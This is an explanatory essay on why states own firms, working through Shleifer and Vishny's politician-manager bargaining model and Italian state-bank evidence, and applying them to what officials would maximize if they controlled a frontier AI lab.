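# Political objectives of state-owned firms and what a government AI lab would maximize

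## What is a state-owned firm, and what would count as a government AI lab?

A state-owned firm is an enterprise that produces goods or services and in which the state holds the shares, the control, or both. Such firms run railways, power stations, oil fields, banks and airlines. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2024) counted 126 of them among the 500 largest companies by revenue, up from 34 in 2000. Economists have argued for decades about whether governments own these firms to serve the public where private business would not, or whether politicians keep them to win votes, reward friends and look powerful. The argument now bears on artificial intelligence because some researchers, executives and commentators want a government to take charge of the laboratories that train the most capable AI models, or expect one to do so.

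The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) offers something close to an official definition. It covers any enterprise in which the state exercises ownership or control. A state can have control without a majority of the votes if it can appoint most of the board or name the chief executive. A "golden share", a special share that carries a veto, may also give the state control if the veto is broad enough. Ordinary regulation, such as safety rules for all airlines, normally doesn't count.

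### Who decides and who pays

Economists divide ownership into control rights, the power to decide what a firm does, and cash-flow rights, the claim to its profits and the burden of its losses. When one person owns and runs a café, she holds both, so the distinction is easy to miss. It is clearer if Rosa puts up the money and her brother runs the café. She keeps the profit and covers the losses, while he decides whom to hire, what to serve and when to close. If he hires three idle cousins, he earns the family's gratitude while Rosa pays the cousins' wages.

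Many state firms look like Rosa's café. The treasury (and behind it the taxpayer) is in Rosa's position, and a minister does the hiring. *Politicians and Firms*, a 1994 working paper by the economists Shleifer and Vishny, starts from this split. It lets the private share of a firm's cash flow take any value from zero to one and treats control as a separate question, so a politician can fully control a firm whatever share of its cash flow the state owns. A government can give managers control while the treasury keeps the profits, which is known as corporatization. It can also leave the profits with private shareholders and control the firm's decisions itself.

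### Three views of why states own firms

The social view is the traditional one, and both supporters and critics credit it to Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, who set it out in 1980. Markets fail when, for example, a monopolist charges too much or the owners of a factory that pollutes a river ignore the harm to people downstream. On this view, a government that cares about general welfare sets up a firm to do what private owners would not. The firm produces efficiently, charges prices close to what its output costs society, and takes the people downstream into account. A state bank would lend to worthwhile projects that private banks pass over. The same reasoning applies to AI, since most victims of a catastrophic accident with a powerful model would not be customers of the lab that built it.

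The agency view still assumes that the government means well, but not that its firms are efficient. Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, traces it to work by Jean Tirole, Abhijit Banerjee, Oliver Hart and others in the 1990s. A state firm has many goals, most of them hard to measure, so its owners cannot tie a manager's pay closely to results. The view predicts that the firm will pursue the right goals, but that its managers will put in less effort than private ones would or divert resources to their own benefit, perhaps with a later private-sector job in mind. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that when quality matters a great deal and is hard to check, strong rewards for output can do harm, and an owner may do better with weak incentives. The worry that AI companies rush out their products is a similar concern.

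The political view also drops the assumption that the government means well. Shleifer and Vishny assume that politicians want support from organised groups such as trade unions, and that state firms are a convenient way to win it. They predict that these firms will employ too many workers, pay them too much, put factories in the wrong places, and make products that please politicians more than customers. In one of their examples, the Italian state steel company ILVA had plants near Naples that never made anything and existed to put people on the payroll. They also cite French politicians, who wanted the Concorde when a different jetliner would have found more buyers, and communist officials in Russia, who told factories to make arms when consumers wanted goods. Jobs, prestige and weapons can all be called political goods, meaning things a firm supplies that benefit the politician who controls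 it.

A bloated, loss-making state firm fits all three explanations. As Sapienza points out, low profits could mean that the firm serves society at a cost, that its managers are not working hard, or that it benefits some politician's supporters, so one has to look at where the money goes. The agency and political views are especially hard to tell apart because both predict waste. They differ over whether the people at the top would stop it if they could. Shleifer and Vishny think they usually would not. Everyone knew which British coal mines were inefficient, and governments kept them open anyway. A minister who only lacked information would also want to put managers on incentive contracts, yet state firms hardly ever use them. In French-speaking Africa, where some did, politicians often cancelled the contracts once managers began to lay people off.

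They do concede that ignorance at the top is a plausible explanation of what goes wrong in new and uncertain public investments "such as those in research and development". A frontier AI lab is an especially clear example of such an investment. A minister can count coal miners more easily than he can tell whether a training run is going well, or whether the engineers who assure him that a model is safe are right. So the agency view may explain more about an AI lab than its record with mines and airlines would suggest, even if the political view is correct about what the minister wants.

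### Frontier AI, safety and the government AI lab

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* defines the frontier in nearly the same words. A model that led the field two years ago is no longer at the frontier, and a lab whose models are good but well behind the best is not a frontier lab.

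Safety here means work and restraint that lower the chance of serious accidents, loss of control over an AI system, or catastrophic misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes loss of control as AI disempowering humanity while pursuing goals that do not match humanity's interests, and misuse as malicious or careless people causing a catastrophe with AI, for instance by building a biological weapon. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit at the pessimistic end of the field, and regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI soon, but their definitions are usable without that forecast. A lab that employs a hundred safety researchers but releases every model on schedule, whatever they find, is doing the work without the restraint. Restraint is the harder part when a rival is close behind,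 because delaying a release can lose the lab its lead.

Some measures serve both safety and national advantage. A lab that guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) keeps them from both terrorists and foreign armies. Good security is therefore weak evidence of how a government ranks the two aims. It is easier to tell from what the government does when safety would mean giving up a lead.

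A government AI lab is an organisation that trains frontier AI models and in which officials decide on training, release and use, regardless of who owns the shares. The definition is based on control because whoever controls the lab makes the dangerous decisions, which are whether to start or stop a training run and whether to release a model. A government AI lab therefore need not be a state-owned firm. The OECD reserves that label for bodies whose activities are largely economic, meaning that a private operator could in principle carry them on for profit. A ministry unit that trained models for the army and sold nothing would not qualify. Lessons from state firms apply only partly to such a unit, because it has no customers to overcharge and no profits to forgo. But the political view requires only a politician who has control and something to gain from using it, and Shleifer and Vishny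 also draw on evidence from ordinary government agencies. According to figures they cite, American municipal departments employed 20 to 30 percent more people than private contractors for the same output.

### The forms state involvement can take

The state can get involved in frontier AI in at least five ways, and they differ in who pays and who decides.

| Form | Who takes the profit and bears the loss | Who decides on training and release |
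|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Treasury | Officials |
| State laboratory run by a contractor | Treasury; the contractor earns a fee | Officials, on the advice of the contractor's staff |
| State-owned company | Treasury, sometimes with outside shareholders | Officials, or managers if the firm has been through corporatization |
| Minority stake | Mostly private shareholders | Managers, unless the stake carries special powers |
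| Private ownership under state direction | Private shareholders | Managers, up to the point where officials can order or forbid |

Both a government agency like NASA, which is the simple case, and a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor would count as government AI labs. The United States usually uses contractor-run laboratories for nuclear weapons work. The Department of Energy owns Los Alamos and sets its programme, for example, but an outside organisation employs the scientists. Officials make the final decisions, but because the people who understand the work are employed by the contractor, officials may in practice just approve what the contractor recommends.

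A state-owned company that builds AI may or may not count as a government AI lab. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim cites the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power producer, as the precedent for public control of computing and electricity. Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for the dam and factories on the Tennessee River and later put the river's power under the authority. A company of that kind would be a government AI lab if its charter let officials decide on training and release. If the charter left those decisions to independent managers, it would be a state firm that builds AI.

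A minority stake alone doesn't change who makes a firm's decisions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its equity, through a fund modeled on the one that pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from oil. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, complained of "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Such a stake would give the government a share of the profits and little else. A golden share with a safety veto, which Kim reports some advocates want, could let officials stop a release without giving them a claim on the profits, but it would not let them order a training run.

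Private ownership under state direction is the hardest form to classify, and both the United States and China have been experimenting with it. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, restrict access to its model Fable 5 because officials believed that users could get around its safeguards. The restrictions ended late that month, after weeks of talks and added protections from Anthropic. OpenAI also changed a model during talks with officials before release, and Altman told Fortune that government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick". Yet the executive order then in force rejected licensing and offered labs a voluntary 30-day route for showing models to the government early. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from mid-2026, describes the Fable 5 restrictions as an improvised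 decision among cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House, with no settled answer about who had the authority. Officials held up a release, but the episode gave them no say over what Anthropic trained next, so Anthropic did not become a government AI lab.

Chinese officials have far more ways to influence AI labs than American officials do, including registration rules for models, influence over who gets computing power, and Communist Party channels into companies. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize labs it can already steer, and that a takeover could drive out the engineers who make them competitive. On the definition used here, Chinese labs are closer to being government labs than American ones are, and they would become government labs if officials routinely chose which models to train.

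### Who has asked for a government lab

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*, in which he forecast that the US government would end up running an AI project comparable to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He argued that officials would not leave superhuman AI to start-ups once they grasped what it would mean for military power. Barnett and Scher trace their scenario of a "US National Project", which they dislike, to him and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They rate the danger of misuse as low under such a project and high under light regulation, because a single owner can impose safeguards and keep the technology from spreading. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and they expect the project to raise the danger of war. These ratings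 are the two researchers' judgements and are not based on measurement.

According to Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders*, Altman said in early March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman added that he had thought so for a long time, and he supported a close partnership between governments and AI companies. He does not seem to have thought a government project likely, and he is an unusual source on the question because his company would be the first candidate for a takeover.

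The fullest recent proposal is *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026). They argue that the state should take over the companies if investors decide they cannot make money. They complain that both labs began with a promise to build AI for humanity's benefit and then gave in to commercial pressure. Schneier and Sanders would split each company, turning the research side into something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress and running the data centres as a public utility. Public models could then be open to inspection and free of advertising. Schneier and Sanders would also end the pursuit of AGI, which they call "fanciful and anti-social", and have the public limit spending on training according to costs and benefits.

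Aschenbrenner's institution exists to stay ahead of China, whereas theirs might fall behind the frontier within a year or two and still count as a success. Other advocates argue from AI's dangers. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Among opponents, Adam Thierer observes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every big advance in communications technology brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs.

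As of late 2026, no government is known to run a frontier lab. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore have public AI labs, as Schneier and Sanders note, but none of the three trains models that compete with the leaders. Private companies build the leading American models. In October, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to press reports cited in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A firm about to be nationalized would be unlikely to do this. After the congressional elections in November, Wiblin suggested in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Chinese spies may have fuller access to American frontier models than the US government does. A secret programme is conceivable, but a frontier programme would need chips, electricity and well-known researchers in quantities that are hard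 to hide.

So there is no government AI lab to study. To judge what officials would try to achieve if they took charge of training and release, we have to look at what politicians have done with the firms they controlled and what states have done with other dangerous technology.

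## How does the political theory of state firms work?

Shleifer and Vishny's 1994 model, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, treats a state firm's behavior as the outcome of a bargain between a politician and a manager. The politician wants the firm to supply something that wins him support, and the manager wants money. The taxpayers who cover much of the cost take no part in the bargain. The model is short enough to work through by hand, which is worth doing because some of its results are surprising, such as the finding that ownership makes no difference in one version.

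### What each side wants

In the basic model, the political good is jobs. A firm earns a profit π before it hires anyone it doesn't need. It may then hire L unneeded workers, who produce nothing and each earn a wage w. The wage has to be higher than they could get elsewhere, or the job would be no favour to them. B(L) is the value of these jobs to the politician, in money. In return for them, a union may back him or the workers may agree not to riot.

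Private shareholders own a fraction *a* of the profits and the treasury owns the rest. Shleifer and Vishny assume that the manager serves the private shareholders, so they treat *a* as the manager's share. The value of *a* is close to 0 in a state firm and close to 1 in an ordinary private firm.

The politician can make unneeded hiring worth the manager's while by getting the treasury to pay the firm a subsidy t. Some of that money comes back, because the treasury is a shareholder, so what matters is the net subsidy:

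T = at + (1 − a)wL

Suppose the treasury owns 60 percent of a firm and gives it 10, and the firm spends 5 of that on unneeded workers. The other 5 is extra profit, of which the treasury collects 3. The net subsidy is therefore 7, which matches the formula: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. If the treasury owns the whole firm, the net subsidy equals the wages of the unneeded workers, because the rest of the money returns to the treasury as profit.

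C(T) is the cost of the net subsidy, T, to the politician rather than to the treasury. He has to use effort and favours to get it past the finance ministry, the central bank and anyone else who represents taxpayers. This usually costs him less than T, because he is spending the public's money and the public is too scattered to organise against him. Shleifer and Vishny allow for exceptions, such as a medieval king who owned the treasury and so paid in full for whatever he gave away. They think the same may have been true of Marcos in the Philippines and Mobutu in Zaire. Economists who assume a benevolent government usually put C(T) above T, because taxes discourage work and investment, and a benevolent politician would count that damage as well as the money.

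One side may also bribe the other. If b is a bribe from the manager to the politician, the politician ends up with B(L) − C(T) + b and the manager with aπ + T − wL − b.

### When the politician controls hiring

If nobody can pay bribes and the politician decides both the hiring and the subsidy, he will set them so that the manager is only just willing to stay. The model sets that point at zero, so aπ + T − wL = 0, and the subsidy is T = wL − aπ. The private shareholders' profits, aπ, go first toward the wages of unneeded workers, wL, and the treasury covers the rest.

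The politician now has only L to choose, and he picks it to make B(L) − C(wL − aπ) as large as possible. One more worker brings him B'(L) in support. The same worker requires w more in subsidy, and each unit of subsidy costs him C'(T) in political trouble. He stops hiring when the two are equal:

B'(L) = wC'(T)

If the politician paid the workers with his own money, he would stop hiring at B'(L) = w. He hires past that point as long as C'(T) is below 1.

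As an invented example, let the wage be 1 and the profit 4, and let B(L) = 1.4L − L²/20 and C(T) = T²/20. The first unneeded worker is then worth 1.35 to the politician and the tenth only 0.45, while each further unit of subsidy is harder to get than the last. Since B'(L) = 1.4 − L/10 and C'(T) = T/10, the politician's condition becomes L + T = 14.

In a pure state firm a is 0, so T equals L and both are 7. The politician gets 7.35 in support and pays 2.45 in political trouble for a subsidy of 7, which leaves him 4.9 ahead. (Strictly speaking, a manager with no share of the profits has no reason to care about them. Shleifer and Vishny answer that a more profitable firm has more cars, carpets and housing for him to divert.)

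If private shareholders own the whole firm but the politician still controls hiring, perhaps through regulation, then a is 1 and T = L − 4, which gives L = 9 and T = 5. The politician's net gain rises to 7.3. He hires more people than before and asks the treasury for less, because he can now spend the shareholders' 4 as well. Shleifer and Vishny think this is why Swedish politicians were happy with heavily regulated private firms, which had to provide social services to their employees. They warn that selling a firm without giving up control can make it less efficient than it was under state ownership.

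### When the manager controls hiring

A manager who controls hiring takes on no unneeded workers unless someone pays him to, and a politician who gets nothing from the firm pays it no subsidy. Without a deal, the number of unneeded workers (L) and the subsidy (T) are therefore both zero. But a deal can make both the manager and the politician better off at the taxpayers' expense.

To work out which deal they reach, the model uses Nash bargaining, a standard method that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The politician gains B(L) − C(T) and the manager gains T − wL. The best deal still satisfies B'(L) = wC'(T), so L + T is still 14, and it also satisfies

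C'(T) = [B(L) − C(T)] / (T − wL)

With the example's numbers, this becomes 3L² − 70L + 294 = 0. One root is L ≈ 5.5, which gives T ≈ 8.5. The other, L ≈ 17.8, is ruled out because it would make the subsidy negative. So the firm employs about 5.5 unneeded workers, the politician gains a net 2.6, and the manager gains 3.0 on top of his share of the profits.

When managers take control of the firm from the politician, it wastes less labour but takes more public money, because he now has to pay it to keep the extra workers he could previously order it to employ. Shleifer and Vishny see the same pattern in the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, when managers took control of their enterprises and subsidies rose, though they admit that assuming no bribes is questionable in that case.

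### When both sides can pay each other

If bribes are free and reliable, the two men can maximise their joint gain and then split it with cash. The bribe cancels out of the total, so they maximise B(L) − C(T) + aπ + T − wL. They hire until B'(L) = w and draw on the treasury until C'(T) = 1. In the example, L = 4 and T = 10, regardless of who owns the shares or controls hiring.

| Who controls hiring | Who owns the profits | Unneeded workers (L) | Net subsidy (T) | Politician's gain | Manager's final payoff |
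|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | Treasury | 7 | 7 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Politician | Private shareholders | 9 | 5 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Manager | Private shareholders | 5.5 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Either, with free bribes | Either | 4 | 10 | Depends on the bribe | Depends on the bribe |
| Social optimum | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | His share of the profits |

The public would be best off if the firm employed no unneeded workers and received no subsidy, but the public takes no part in the bargaining, so none of the arrangements produces that outcome.

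### Why ownership can be irrelevant

The result with unrestricted bribes is a version of the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain and pay each other freely will reach the same efficient arrangement whoever starts with the rights. Here the arrangement is efficient only for the politician and the manager. If a politician in charge of a state firm insists on a fifth idle worker, he has to accept a smaller bribe. He stops at four because he bears the cost of the worker just as an owner would.

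Ownership and control do affect the size of the bribe. In the example, the manager pays the politician 5.55 in the state firm, 8.75 in the private firm under political control, and 3.1 when the manager controls hiring. The largest bribe fits Italy, where, according to Shleifer and Vishny, private firms paid enormous sums to the politicians who regulated them.

A similar result holds without corruption. Laffont (1994), in *Comment on "Public versus Regulated Private Enterprise," by Willig*, reports earlier theorists' finding that a public firm and a regulated private one are equivalent if the government can write a complete contract, one that covers everything that might happen. Ownership matters only if some deal is impossible to write down or enforce.

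Corrupt deals are hard to enforce. A politician who has taken money to allow layoffs can demand the jobs back a month later, and the manager has little hope of enforcing the deal in court. Bribery is also illegal in most countries. Shleifer and Vishny therefore consider limited corruption the more realistic case, and then study the extreme in which bribes are impossible.

They also find that ordinary bribes from managers to politicians reduce overstaffing, which seems at odds with evidence that countries with more corruption are poorer and grow more slowly. They argue that firms pay bribes to escape political control, so bribery and control occur together, but the control causes the harm. That may be right, but the model takes political control as given, so it leaves out the possibility that officials create new rules to collect bribes for waiving them.

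### Control matters more than shares

Without bribes, moving control from the politician to the manager always lowers L and raises T, however the shares are divided. Moving shares has no reliable effect. If the politician has control, private ownership gives the politician more to spend and makes things worse. If the manager has control, the division of shares between the manager and the treasury does not affect the bargain, because the manager keeps his share of the original profits whether or not he makes a deal.

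This is an argument for corporatization, and Western advisers in Eastern Europe pressed for it in the early 1990s. Some market socialists wanted to corporatize the firms but leave the profits with the state. The model implied that selling the shares would change nothing once managers were in charge, and the economists who built it found that hard to believe.

When the manager owns little of the firm, the odd result depends on the treasury paying out a large sum and getting most of it back. If he controls hiring but owns only a tenth of the firm, the treasury has to pay the firm about 35.6 to give him the same 3.0 as before, because nine-tenths of whatever the firm doesn't spend on unneeded workers goes back to the treasury. The net subsidy is still 8.5 on paper, but it is hard to imagine a finance minister defending the payment on that basis.

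### Subsidies that look indecent

Shleifer and Vishny solve the puzzle with what they call a "decency" constraint. A government can subsidise a struggling firm and say that it is saving jobs, but voters will object if the money makes rich shareholders richer. In the model, the government cannot openly subsidise a firm if the subsidy would leave its manager with more than some amount K.

If the ceiling K is 3.5, a manager who owns all of a firm with profits of 4 gets 4 by turning the politician down and at most 3.5 by taking a subsidy. He turns it down and hires nobody he doesn't need. A manager who owns a tenth of the same firm gets only 0.4 without a deal and 3.4 with one, which is under the ceiling. He accepts, and the firm again employs 5.5 unneeded workers. Private ownership now makes a difference because a manager with a large enough stake gets more from the firm's profits than the ceiling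 allows him to get from a deal.

The ceiling makes no difference to a private firm that only breaks even, because its owner gets nothing without a deal and 3.0 with one, well below the ceiling. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that governments should sell their most profitable firms first, although the conventional advice was to start with the worst. They report that Russia's very unprofitable firms kept their subsidies after privatization and barely changed, while potentially profitable ones began to lay people off and change their products.

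*A Theory of Privatisation* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. When a state firm keeps too many workers, it makes less profit than it could have, and few people notice the difference. To get a private firm to keep them, the government has to pay it openly, which is harder to defend. This explanation is more convincing than the decency constraint because it depends on what voters can see, whereas K limits only the manager's final wealth, not the size of the government's payment.

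### Why politicians keep control

In the example, the politician gains 4.9 or 7.3 with control of the firm and 2.6 without it, so he never gives it up willingly. He may want to take over a bankrupt firm, since a company that is worthless to its shareholders can still win him votes. Shleifer and Vishny cite the Labour governments that nationalised failing British industries in the 1960s and could count on the votes of union members.

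A politician with no control over hiring has reason to keep the manager's stake small, because a manager with a large stake is harder to tempt. That would explain why incentive contracts are so rare in state firms. It may also explain why governments often buy on a cost-plus basis, paying suppliers their costs plus a fee. A fixed price would encourage suppliers to cut costs, but if the contract is meant to provide well-paid jobs, cutting costs would mean cutting those jobs.

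The basic model cannot explain why governments privatize, so Shleifer and Vishny add the treasury as a player with its own aims. If a stronger finance ministry doubles the political cost of every subsidy in the example, unneeded employment in the state firm falls from 7 to about 4.7, and the politician has less reason to keep the firm. Privatization also depends on the votes at stake. British and French conservatives couldn't expect state employees' votes and couldn't easily replace the employees, so they sold the firms. Greek conservatives could replace almost everyone, including air traffic controllers, and there was little talk of selling.

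The theory predicts that the better a country's civil service protects state firms from politicians, the less politicians gain from owning those firms and the more likely they are to sell them. The main example is France, which has a strong and fairly independent civil service.

Electoral competition doesn't necessarily reduce waste. If politicians compete by promising jobs, B(L) and waste both rise, whereas a dictator who feels safe has little need to win support with jobs and may just take kickbacks. Shleifer and Vishny add that politicians can also compete by promising lower taxes, which would probably reduce waste.

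### Does the public get anything for its money?

The social optimum is zero only because Shleifer and Vishny leave the political benefit, B(L), out of social welfare. They treat it as a transfer between politicians, since one who wins votes by handing out jobs takes those votes from a rival, and society is no better off. Welfare then includes only a cost m for each unneeded worker, who could have produced something elsewhere, and a cost s for each unit of net subsidy, because of the damage that taxes do. Welfare is −mL − sT, which is highest when both L and T are zero.

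Even if one accepts this, the ranking of the arrangements depends on the two costs. L and T add up to 14 in every row of the table except the optimum, so fewer unneeded workers means a larger subsidy. If an unneeded worker costs society 1 and a unit of subsidy costs 0.3, political control of a private firm is the worst arrangement, with a loss of 10.5. The state firm loses 9.1, the manager-run firm 8.0, and the corrupt bargain 7.0. If a unit of subsidy costs more than an unneeded worker, the order reverses and the corrupt bargain is the worst. Shleifer and Vishny say their case for managerial control depends on wasted labour being the bigger problem, which they believed it was in Russia and Eastern Europe.

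A more serious difficulty is that the political good could be something socially valuable, such as low pollution. The same equations would then describe a politician who maximises social welfare, as they write in an endnote. Suppose the numbers in the example stay the same, but L stands for units of pollution that the firm cleans up beyond what is profitable. The state firm then cleans up 7 units, the manager-run firm 5.5, and the private firm under political control 9, with the smallest subsidy of the three. If clean air is worth as much to the public as to the politician, political control is an advantage.

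In *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, Maskin (1996) makes the same objection in general terms. In his simplified version of the theory, a government with full control maximises its own objective plus profit, while a private firm maximises profit alone. The private firm serves society better only if the government's combined objective tracks social welfare less closely than profit does. If the government's own objective is the benefit to consumers, state control is more efficient. Maskin concludes that the theory needs a fuller account of what governments want.

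Shleifer and Vishny's model explains how a politician gets what he wants from a firm, but it assumes that he wants the wrong things. They base this assumption on examples like overstaffed airlines and coal mines that no one would close, and they say the main limitation of their work is that they don't derive the politician's goals from a model of politics. Laffont calls it "nondebatable" that officials have private agendas, but he argues that good democratic institutions put strong limits on them. How far officials stray from the public interest then depends on the country, which is why he considers privatization more a question for political science than for economics. Shleifer and Vishny's contrast between France and Greece supports him.

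### A government that means well but is badly informed

The main rival explanation is the agency view. In Laffont and Tirole's version, from their 1993 book on regulation and procurement, bureaucrats stand between a well-meaning politician and the managers, who know the true costs. The bureaucrats have their own interests, so managers can win them over, which is known as capture. The politician then acts on bad information and ends up with an inefficient firm she didn't want.

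The British coal mines are strong evidence that those at the top knew the facts. They are weaker evidence that their motives were selfish, because a well-meaning, informed government can still be unable to stick to a sensible policy.

One such case comes from a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Maskin, which Maskin summarises. A bank can't tell quick projects from slow ones before it funds them. Each project costs 1 per period, and slow ones need two periods. Suppose a slow project returns 1.5. Its total cost is 2, so the bank would refuse it if it knew the project was slow. But by the time the bank finds out, it has already spent the first 1. Spending another 1 to get 1.5 now makes sense, so it pays again. People with slow projects foresee this, so they apply for funding. Economists call this a soft budget constraint because the funder cannot hold a project to its original budget. The problem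 arises without a selfish politician, and the bank knows the project is slow when it agrees to the second payment.

Maskin also describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopolist takes advantage of the government's good intentions. Suppose a firm could make a profit of 3 by modernising. If it doesn't, it loses 1, but the public still gains 10 from its output, so a government that cares about the public would pay up to 10 to keep it open. If the firm can bargain for half of that, it receives 5 and has 4 left after covering its loss, which is more than it would make by modernising. An observer would see a government knowingly paying for a firm's waste year after year, much as Shleifer and Vishny describe the coal mines.

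Laffont likewise notes that a government's limited ability to commit itself may produce results similar to a selfish official's. So neither bailouts nor waste can show which theory is right. The incentive contracts in French-speaking Africa are better evidence, because the politicians who cancelled them gave direct orders to carry on as before. A well-meaning government might break a promise to pay a bonus, but it is much harder to see why it would order the waste to continue unless it cared a great deal about the workers about to lose their jobs.

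The theories also differ over how ownership affects information. In Schmidt's (1995) model, from *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, ownership determines who has inside information, and privatization lets the government credibly promise to reward a manager who cuts costs. In *Privatization, Information and Incentives*, David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz argue that the main difference is that a government can intervene more easily in a firm it owns. This is sometimes useful, but it also means nobody believes the government's promise to stay out.

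Laffont doubts that owners are always better informed. He recalls the French finance ministry complaining that it knew less about some firms after the state took them over. Before the takeover, the firms had to give the ministry information to justify their subsidies. Afterward, their directors had the political connections to go straight to the president. The state also loses a source of information when it buys a listed firm outright, because the firm no longer has a share price that reflects what investors know about it.

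### What the concession means for a research lab

*Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) extends the exception for research and development to defence contracts. A government lab that trained frontier AI for national security would fall under both exceptions, so the paper's evidence from coal mines and airlines doesn't directly apply to it.

The concession, though, covers only whether a politician can see what he is getting, and leaves open what he wants. An official who cannot judge a research programme can still want it for the prestige or the weapons. The same 1993 paper attributes the Soviet Union's huge output of military goods to its leaders' concern for their own security, and some of those goods must have come out of uncertain research. Economists can also accept both theories. Laffont, who did as much as anyone to develop the agency view, sketches a political-economy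 theory of privatization in *Privatisation et incitations*.

The bargain between politician and manager changes in a lab. In the model, the politician can count the unneeded workers, which lets him hold the manager's gain from the bargain to zero. He has much less power to do this if he can't tell an idle researcher from a busy one, or a hopeless experiment from one that needs another year. He formally controls the lab, but the outcome may move towards the third row of the table, where the manager gets more public money and supplies less of what the politician wanted. The lab's director would have a good deal of freedom, which could be good or bad depending on the director.

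The soft budget constraint also applies better to research than to mining, because research costs a great deal before anyone knows whether it has worked. According to Maskin, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu used it to help explain why the Soviet Union was relatively poor at developing new technology. In *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (1998), they show that a funder who can't credibly threaten to stop bad projects has good reason to screen all projects more strictly beforehand. The screening causes delays, and the bureaucrats who do it also reject promising ideas. A government lab might therefore be slow to approve a new line of work and then reluctant to end it.

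Dividing the money between funders can make the threat to stop funding slow projects believable, at least in the Dewatripont and Maskin model. If a slow project has to go to a second bank for its second payment, the first bank must share the eventual return, so it supervises the project less carefully. The project may then be worth too little for the second bank to fund. People with slow projects expect this and never apply. The threat is believable because supervision is weaker, which would be undesirable in a lab whose work is dangerous.

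The two theories imply opposite policies on openness between the lab and the officials in charge. If the government means well but lacks information, it should send in auditors and scientific advisers, and everyone gains when officials learn more. On the political view, an official who learns more can make the lab serve his own purposes more closely. Laffont, discussing Robert Willig's work on public and private monopolies, says that incomplete information may keep an official who isn't benevolent from pursuing a private agenda. Better inspection of a government lab would help the officials who read the reports get what they want from it, so it would make the lab safer if they wanted safety.

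## Do state firms in practice serve political goals?

The record of state firms offers some evidence of what officials want, but much of it is hard to interpret because waste is consistent with the social, agency and political views alike. The useful studies look for a pattern that only one of these views predicts, such as cheaper loans where the ruling party is strong.

Most of these studies are about banks, partly because a loan has a price, a date and a customer, so economists can compare how two banks treat the same borrower. Banks are also unusually tempting to politicians. Dinc (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, points out that outsiders can't easily tell a political loan from an ordinary one, that losses may stay hidden until the loan falls due, and that a bank can lend to any industry. If he is right, the findings on banks probably overstate how much politicians use other state firms.

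### Cheap loans where the party is strong

In 1995 state banks held 58 percent of Italy's bank assets. Until 1993 a committee chose the people who ran these banks, and parties had seats on it in proportion to their strength in parliament. On one day in October 1992 the committee appointed 72 chairmen, deputy chairmen and chief executives.

Sapienza used confidential records of what 85 Italian banks charged 6,968 companies between 1991 and 1995. She compared only credit lines, the most common kind of business loan in Italy, pairing each one from a state bank with one from a private bank in the same year. In almost nine out of ten pairs, both loans went to the same company, and in the rest she matched companies by industry, region, size and a credit score that all the banks could see. State banks charged 0.23 percentage points less on average. The state banks were larger, and larger banks tend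 to charge more, so adjusting for size and other differences between the banks widened the gap to 0.44 points, or €4,400 a year on a €1 million loan.

The discount alone doesn't show a political motive, because a state bank might also lend cheaply to help companies that private banks neglect, or because it sets prices badly. But Sapienza found the same discount for companies that also borrowed from private banks. On average these companies used less than 14 percent of their private credit lines, so they weren't short of credit. Large companies also got bigger discounts than small ones. Both findings count against the social view. Discounts were larger in the poor south than in the north (0.45 points against 0.18, before adjustment), but that fits regional aid as well as patronage, which was also more widespread in the south.

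To separate the two, Sapienza searched newspapers for the party of each state bank's chairman and found it for 36 banks. She then checked whether a bank charged less in provinces where its chairman's party had won more votes. Her strictest test compares what each bank charges in different provinces, and what different state banks charge the same company. A company in Avellino might borrow from one bank chaired by a Christian Democrat and another chaired by a Socialist. Both banks are lending to the same company in the same poor province, so regional aid gives them no reason to charge it different rates. If the Christian Democrat's bank charges less in Avellino than elsewhere, general bad management doesn't explain that either.

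The estimates imply that a Christian Democrat's bank charged 0.125 percentage points less in Avellino, where the party had 52 percent of the vote, than in Bolzano in the far north, where it had 7 percent. This is good evidence of a political motive, but the effect is small. Even between these two extremes, the difference is less than a third of the average discount. The rest of the discount could come from regional policy, poor pricing or favours that don't follow election results. Sapienza says her results don't rule out social goals or weak incentives.

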